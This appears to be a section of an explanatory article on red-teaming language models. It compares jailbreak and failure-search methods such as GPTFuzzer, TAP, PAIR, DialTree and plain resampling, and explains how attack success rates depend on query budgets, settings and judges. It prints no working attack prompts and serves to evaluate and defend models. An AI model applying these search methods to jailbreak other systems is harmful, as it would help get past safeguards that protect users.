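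### Finding failures that the model would really produce

Searches that push a model towards failure can also produce failures unlike those the model would produce by itself, but a developer who wants to know what users might see needs typical examples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods by how closely their failures match the model's own distribution of failures.

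For each of 20 ordinary prompts, Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model released in 2026. They then searched the resulting billion responses for seven features that a simple text pattern can detect, such as profanity, a Chinese character in an English answer, or a word repeated three times in a row. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and feature, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Because the samples were so large, they had hundreds of examples of even the rarest features.

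A method passed the basic test if at least 10 percent of its responses had the feature. Xun and colleagues then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its examples and the genuine ones in both directions. Both divergences are zero for a perfect match. The forward divergence is high if the method misses kinds of response that the model produces, and the reverse divergence is high if the method produces responses that the model would almost never give.

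No method was both efficient and faithful. Methods that did not train the model, such as adding an instruction to the prompt or shifting the model's hidden representations, improved little after about 100,000 inferences (single passes to generate or score a response). Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples kept improving and caught up after about a million, but it first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling, which these methods are meant to avoid. More sophisticated training methods from earlier work were generally no better.

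On one task, where the feature was profanity with a probability of about one in 18,000, the results were:

| Method | Inferences used | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on genuine examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Selecting the best of several instructions | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Shifting hidden representations | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

A forward divergence of 3.1 means a typical genuine example is about 22 times as likely under the model's own distribution of failures as under the method's. At 25.1, the factor is about 80 billion. Xun and colleagues' example from the last method is largely gibberish containing a swear word. It matches the text pattern but reveals little about how the model would come to swear at a user.

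Methods that did not train the model also had high divergences on two models with about 30 billion parameters. Two more complicated behaviours, which only a language-model judge could recognise, were harder for every method. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so part of that difference comes from longer answers. A developer may learn something from any real failure, even one with a high divergence.

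PosteriorBench did not test bounded continuation analysis or the tree search by Nazeri and colleagues. The tree search uses hidden representations only to decide where to look and keeps the model's own probabilities, so each failure it finds comes with the probability that the model would produce it. These failures can still be unrepresentative, because the search stops when it has used its budget and by then has found only the harmful answers that its score favoured.

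### Known probabilities instead of visit counts

A search over a tree of completions does not need an exploration bonus, a mean reward or repeated visits, because the model gives the exact probability of each edge. A search over a tree of prompts revisits nodes because one trial gives little information about a node's failure rate. In a tree of completions, the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge and from the unexplored part of the tree.

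These probabilities apply to a single prompt, so finding other prompts that cause failures still requires an outer search. Kapoor and colleagues combined the two searches in their version of TAP by building a tree of completions under each prompt. The inner tree reduces the noise in each prompt's score, but the outer search still has to select which prompts to vary next.

Building the inner tree also requires the target's token probabilities. A tester can read them from an open model, but a commercial model's public interface may return only text, or the probabilities of a few tokens. The basic version of transition path sampling needs only completions, as Dorman and colleagues point out, but the tester must be able to make the model continue from a partial answer. If the interface provides neither the probabilities nor a way to continue a partial answer, the tester can only send the whole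 prompt repeatedly and count how many completions fail.

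## What the comparisons show, and how to read a success rate

Any search can raise its success rate by sending more queries, so a fair test of tree search compares it with a simpler method that sends the same number.

### GPTFuzzer against simpler rules

Yu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their versions of GPTFuzzer differed only in the rule for picking seeds. Each started with the same 77 seeds and used 50,000 queries on the same 100 questions. In the table, top-1 ASR is the share of questions on which the single best text caused a failure, and top-5 ASR is the share on which at least one of the five best texts did.

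| Selection rule | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37% | 55% |
| Rotation (round-robin) | 29% | 59% |
| Flat bandit, no tree | 55% | 81% |
| Tree search | 60% | 87% |

The budget allows only 500 new texts, or about 6.5 per initial seed. That can be enough to separate good seeds from useless ones, because each reward averages 100 responses. Suppose mutants of five seeds cause failures on half the questions, and mutants of the other 72 cause none. With c = 0.5 and no penalty on long paths, UCT would give each of the five good seeds about 40 trials and each of the others about four. The five good seeds would get about 200 trials in total, compared with about 32 if the program rotated through the initial seeds. A flat bandit concentrates its trials similarly, so this concentration explains why both bandit rules beat random choice and rotation, but not why the tree beat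 the flat bandit.

Tree search's lead over the flat bandit may be noise. With 100 questions, a success rate near 60 percent has a standard error of about five points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about seven. Tree search beat random choice by 23 points on top-1 ASR, which is more than three standard errors, but it beat the flat bandit by only five points, which is less than one. Using the same questions for every rule makes the comparison somewhat more precise. In the case most favourable to tree search, its best text succeeded on every question where the flat bandit's did, plus five more. If the two texts were equally good, all five of those questions would favour the same text about 6 percent of the time.

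This calculation leaves out the randomness of the search. Yu and colleagues give one figure per rule, without error bars, and mention no repeated runs. In another experiment, they kept the tree search and the budget but changed the initial seeds, and top-1 ASR ranged from 47 to 60 percent. The 30 seeds that had worked on at least one question led to 47 percent, while the 47 seeds that had worked on none led to 53 percent. Seeds that had already worked should not do worse, so chance probably moves these results by about as much as the gap between the tree and the flat bandit.

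The four results have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If repeated runs of one rule varied that much, a tester would need about 20 runs of each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of five points. That would take two million queries. Repeated runs are practical for software fuzzers, and the tests of AlphaFuzz used ten runs each.

Yu and colleagues also drew the trees of kept texts that the four rules produced. Random choice and rotation left fairly balanced trees. The flat bandit's tree was extremely lopsided, because the rule kept returning to the seeds with the highest scores. Tree search explored more seeds than the flat bandit and then put more effort into the branches that had worked. Yu and colleagues attribute its lead to the balance between the two. However, going from the best text to the best five added 27 points for tree search and 26 for the flat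 bandit. Tree search should have gained more from that step if its broader search had found texts that worked on different questions.

How GPTFuzzer rewrote seeds mattered about as much as how it picked them. With tree search but only one of the five kinds of rewriting, its top-1 ASR fell to between 23 and 47 percent. The version that only wrote new texts in the style of the seed scored 37 percent top-1 and 55 percent top-5, the same as picking seeds at random with all five kinds of rewriting.

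### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later results rarely isolate the effect of the tree search. DAMON outperforms ActorAttack, and Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 45.1 percent on GPT-4-Turbo as the best so far, but both results compare complete methods. Chen and colleagues' experiment on Vicuna-7B removed the reward but kept the tree.

DialTree provides a more direct test, but only of training. Replacing the tree with independent conversations lowered the trained policy's success rate by 9.8 points. In that experiment, Guo and colleagues used two branches per node and up to five turns. A full tree therefore contains 32 conversations but takes only 62 queries to the target, because conversations share their opening turns, while 32 independent conversations take up to 160. If both versions trained on 32 conversations per goal, the tree produced a higher success rate with fewer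 queries, and its lead would probably have been larger at an equal number of queries. With 200 test goals, each success rate has a standard error of about three points, and chance differences between training runs add to that.

Guo and colleagues tested the policy without tree search, but they also ran PAIR and TAP, which search at test time, on the same 12 targets. TAP extends PAIR with branching and pruning. Both methods used around 40 queries, and TAP had the higher success rate on ten of the 12 targets, averaging 22.4 percent compared with 17.6 percent for PAIR. Some of this gain may come from pruning off-topic prompts rather than from branching. TAP also does not use UCT, so the result is evidence only for branching.

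The trained policy had a much higher success rate than either method and used fewer queries per test. That count excludes queries sent to the small model during training. The omission matters little to a tester who can train once on a local model and then test many others, but for a single test, the total number of queries is higher than the count suggests.

SEFZ, the fuzzer for agent skills, has no tree. Its bandit beat random choice by 17 skills to 11, out of 50, a lead of 12 percentage points with a standard error of about nine. Together, these experiments support learning from earlier results more strongly than they support arranging those results in a tree.

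### Sending the same question again

A tester can also skip the search and send the unchanged question many times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tried this using questions from a study by Chu and co-workers that compared 17 jailbreak methods. Chu and co-workers gave each method about 50 attempts per question but sent the unchanged questions only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a single attempt succeeded on 31 percent of the 160 questions.

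Chouldechova and colleagues instead sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the choice of tokens much more random than usual. At least one response succeeded on 83 percent of the questions. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88 percent, plus or minus four points, and most of the others had stayed below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Some of the questions were also harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and including them makes a high rate easier for any method to reach.

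*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 on 50 clearly harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of the three judges counted any success. With 100 responses per request, a check for refusal phrases found at least one success on every request, a trained classifier on 80 percent of them, and a Qwen3 model following a detailed scoring guide on 50 percent. In an informal manual review, the figure was about 42 percent. Many of the extra successes in the phrase check were probably incoherent text that contained no refusal.

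Under the Qwen3 judge, none of the eight attack methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested exceeded 30 percent on this model. But each method got at most 25 responses per request, so the result does not show that plain resampling is better at an equal budget. Neither study tested MCTS, but both show that resampling is a strong baseline. GPTFuzzer's comparison lacks that baseline because it rewrites seeds under all four selection rules.

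The missing baseline matters most for the 46 questions on which all 77 initial seeds had failed. Yu and colleagues had tested those seeds with sampling turned off, so each seed had only one possible response per question. GPTFuzzer could make up to 500 attempts per question. If a seed had a 1 percent chance of succeeding with sampling turned on, sending it unchanged 500 times would produce at least one success about 99 percent of the time. Without this baseline, it is unclear how many of GPTFuzzer's successes on these questions required a rewritten prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a stronger baseline, which randomly changes the prompt before each attempt.

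### Why more attempts change the ranking

If question i has a probability pᵢ of producing a failure in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the expected success rate after K attempts per question is

ASR(K) = average over questions of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

The success rate after one attempt does not determine the rest of this curve. Suppose one model always fails on 20 of 100 questions and never on the others, while a second model fails 20 percent of the time on every question. Both have an ASR of 20 percent after one attempt. After 49 attempts, the first model's ASR is still 20 percent, while the second's is nearly 100 percent.

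Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. They drew 49 responses per question under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some questions less likely to produce a failure and raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for one attempt, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

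Comparing methods at different values of K can therefore make one look better only because it had more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper by Huang and co-workers that reports an 89 percent success rate for varying the sampling settings and 31 percent for GCG, a method that optimises a string of tokens at the end of the prompt. The first method got 392 responses per question and GCG got one. If each response to a question had a 1 percent chance of success, the first method would succeed on that question 98 percent of the time. GCG tried 500 versions of its string for each question, so Chouldechova and colleagues propose sampling one response to each of 392 versions as a fairer comparison.

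A ranking can also reverse as the budget grows. In the following calculation, one method has a 2 percent chance per query on every question, and the other has a 60 percent chance on half the questions and none on the rest:

| Queries per question | 2% on every question | 60% on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 34 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 500 | over 99% | 50% |

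The second method looks better with ten queries and the first with 100, so if a paper reported only one of these results, its recommendation would depend on which one.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of two methods on Vicuna-7B reverse when they changed the limits on each. At first, a fixed fictional prompt succeeded on 32 percent of requests with one response each, while a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 percent with five separate searches of up to five rounds. When they gave the fixed prompt five responses and limited the rewriting method to one search of five rounds, the fixed prompt rose to 66 percent and the rewriting method fell to 16 percent. The number of responses may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting method also lost four of its five starting points. They ran each version only once.

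They recommend reporting success as a curve over the number of queries, with unmodified requests tested at the same budget. A company that blocks an account after ten refused requests needs the success rate at ten queries, while the developer of an open model, which anyone can query without limit, needs to know whether the curve levels off. An average number of queries cannot replace the curve because it doesn't show how many questions needed far more queries than average, and it depends on where the tester cut off failed searches.

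The tester also has to define what counts as a query. DialTree counts a five-turn conversation as one attempt, although the target responds five times and any of those responses could be harmful. The share of conversations with a fully harmful response rose from 26.1 percent at the first turn to 60 percent at the fourth. Plotting success against the number of target responses would compare DialTree more fairly with single-turn methods, but it would still omit calls to the rewriting model and the judge, which can cost as much as calls to the target.

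### How much depends on the settings

A search has other settings besides its budget, and papers often report only the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The variant sensitivity measure shows how far the best result lies above the average:

sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

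It is zero if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of test requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

Maple and colleagues ran PAIR on 100 requests with three system prompts and one, two or three rounds of refinement. On Mistral-7B, the best of the nine combinations had an ASR of 69 percent, but the mean was 39.7 percent, which gives a sensitivity of 0.425. For another method, which teaches the model a cipher before sending an encoded request, the best of 36 settings reached 81 percent and the mean was 16 percent. The sensitivity was 0.80, so the best result was about five times the mean.

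This measure depends on which settings the tester includes. Adding ten settings that never work would lower the mean and raise the sensitivity without any change to the method. The settings therefore have to be ones a tester would plausibly use. GPTFuzzer's four sets of initial seeds give a sensitivity of only 0.10, but that figure doesn't cover changes to its exploration constant, stopping probability or penalty on long paths.

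Union coverage combines the effect of different settings with the effect of extra attempts. The PAIR results on Mistral-7B illustrate the difficulty:

| Rounds of refinement | Best system prompt | At least one of three | Expected if successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |

Maple and colleagues conclude that the three system prompts work on different requests. But together the prompts succeed on about as many requests as three unrelated sets of successes would cover, as the last column shows, and much of that total could come from having three chances instead of one. Running the best system prompt three times would show how much. If the branches of a tree search appear to find different failures, they could likewise be compared with repeated runs of the best branch.

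Even at equal budgets and settings, two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues require a definition of what counts as a failure, a population of requests that the test questions represent, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Published tests can fail to meet the first two requirements. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into less common languages ranked first of eight methods under the phrase check, with 96 percent, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly prohibited questions about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two, so a high success rate on such questions is weak evidence about safety.

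### What a search can estimate

The share of a search's queries that cause failures depends partly on how the search divides its queries among the seeds. In the earlier example with five seeds, 38 percent of queries caused failures when the search concentrated on the most productive seed, and 16 percent did when it divided its queries equally among the same seeds, with the same model. Neither figure is the model's failure rate in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not write mutants of prompts chosen to cause failures. To estimate that rate, a tester has to sample real requests at random.

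A single seed's mean reward can also be biased, because the search decides how many trials to give it based on the early results. Suppose a seed succeeds half the time, and a search tries it once and then again only if the first trial succeeded. The recorded mean is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. It averages 0.375, well below the true rate of 0.5, because the search runs a second trial that can correct a lucky first result but not an unlucky one. UCT reduces this bias by returning to neglected seeds, but it may not return often enough in 500 queries to remove it.

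Choosing the best result at the end causes the opposite error, an overestimate, just as passing back the best child's rate can overestimate a branch. GPTFuzzer's top-1 ASR is the highest rate among as many as 500 texts, measured on the same questions that guided the search, so it may be somewhat too high whichever selection rule is used.

Testing on fresh data removes both errors. The tester keeps the chosen text unchanged, draws new test questions, and counts failures in responses that were not used in the search. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues chose the five best texts after 80,000 queries to three models, then tested them on 100 new questions. But that experiment did not compare selection rules, so it doesn't show how much the tree contributed.

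The search's own records are harder to correct afterwards. Transition path sampling can undo its bias toward unusual completions because the factor by which it over-represents each one is known. UCT always picks the node with the highest score, so the other nodes had no chance of selection in that round and there is nothing to reweight. A tester could instead reserve part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from a defined set, such as mutants of the initial seeds. With 100 such prompts and a true failure rate of 10 percent, the standard error would be three percentage points. The result would describe those mutants and not ordinary use, but it would allow a fair comparison between two versions of a model.

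### When a search finds nothing

A search without failures does not prove that none exist. Software testers describe what remains as residual risk, which Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define as the probability that the next test will find a new bug. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates an upper limit for it by treating fuzzing like an ecologist's survey. Each kind of program behaviour is a species, and each input is an observation. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, gives the probability that the next observation belongs to a species not yet seen:

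discovery probability ≈ species seen exactly once / number of observations

If 1,000 inputs have produced 12 behaviours that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 1.2 percent. When many behaviours have occurred only once, testing is still finding new ones and has probably missed many others. A new bug counts as a new behaviour, so the chance of finding a new bug next cannot exceed the chance of finding a new behaviour. A tester can therefore stop when the estimate drops below a chosen threshold. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimator in this way to campaigns that find no vulnerabilities.

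The estimator assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same, but a guided fuzzer keeps useful inputs and builds on them, so the probability of finding a particular error can rise during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias. Because of it, an estimate made early in the campaign may be too low, and the tester may stop too soon. The paper proposes two classes of estimator to deal with this. The bias also affects estimates of how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues discuss a recent hypothesis that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

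To apply Good–Turing to a language model, the tester has to define what counts as a species. If every differently worded response counts as a species, almost all of them occur once, and the estimate is close to 100 percent however safe the model is. If the only species are "failure" and "no failure", a search that found no failures has one species, seen many times, and the estimate is zero. A useful definition lies between these extremes, such as treating responses with similar content as one species, but the estimate then depends on how the tester groups the responses.

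With a yes-or-no judge, the Clopper–Pearson interval is simpler. After 500 queries without a failure, its upper end is 0.74 percent. GPTFuzzer meets the interval's assumptions fairly well until the first failure, because it takes the initial seeds in rotation and the search has not yet adapted to any results. The limit then applies to the average chance that a mutant of the initial seeds causes a flagged failure on that question. With a graded reward, the search would adapt from the start, and the limit would not apply to its later queries.

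A limit of 0.74 percent per query still leaves considerable risk. If the true rate were a tenth of that, an attacker with 5,000 queries would have about a 97 percent chance of success. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a roadmap for the field, restricts the guarantee to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

GPTFuzzer's experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat show what happens when that condition fails. Starting with only the 47 seeds that had never worked, it found no failures in 500 queries on 25 of the 46 difficult questions. It found failures on all 46 when it started with the five best seeds.
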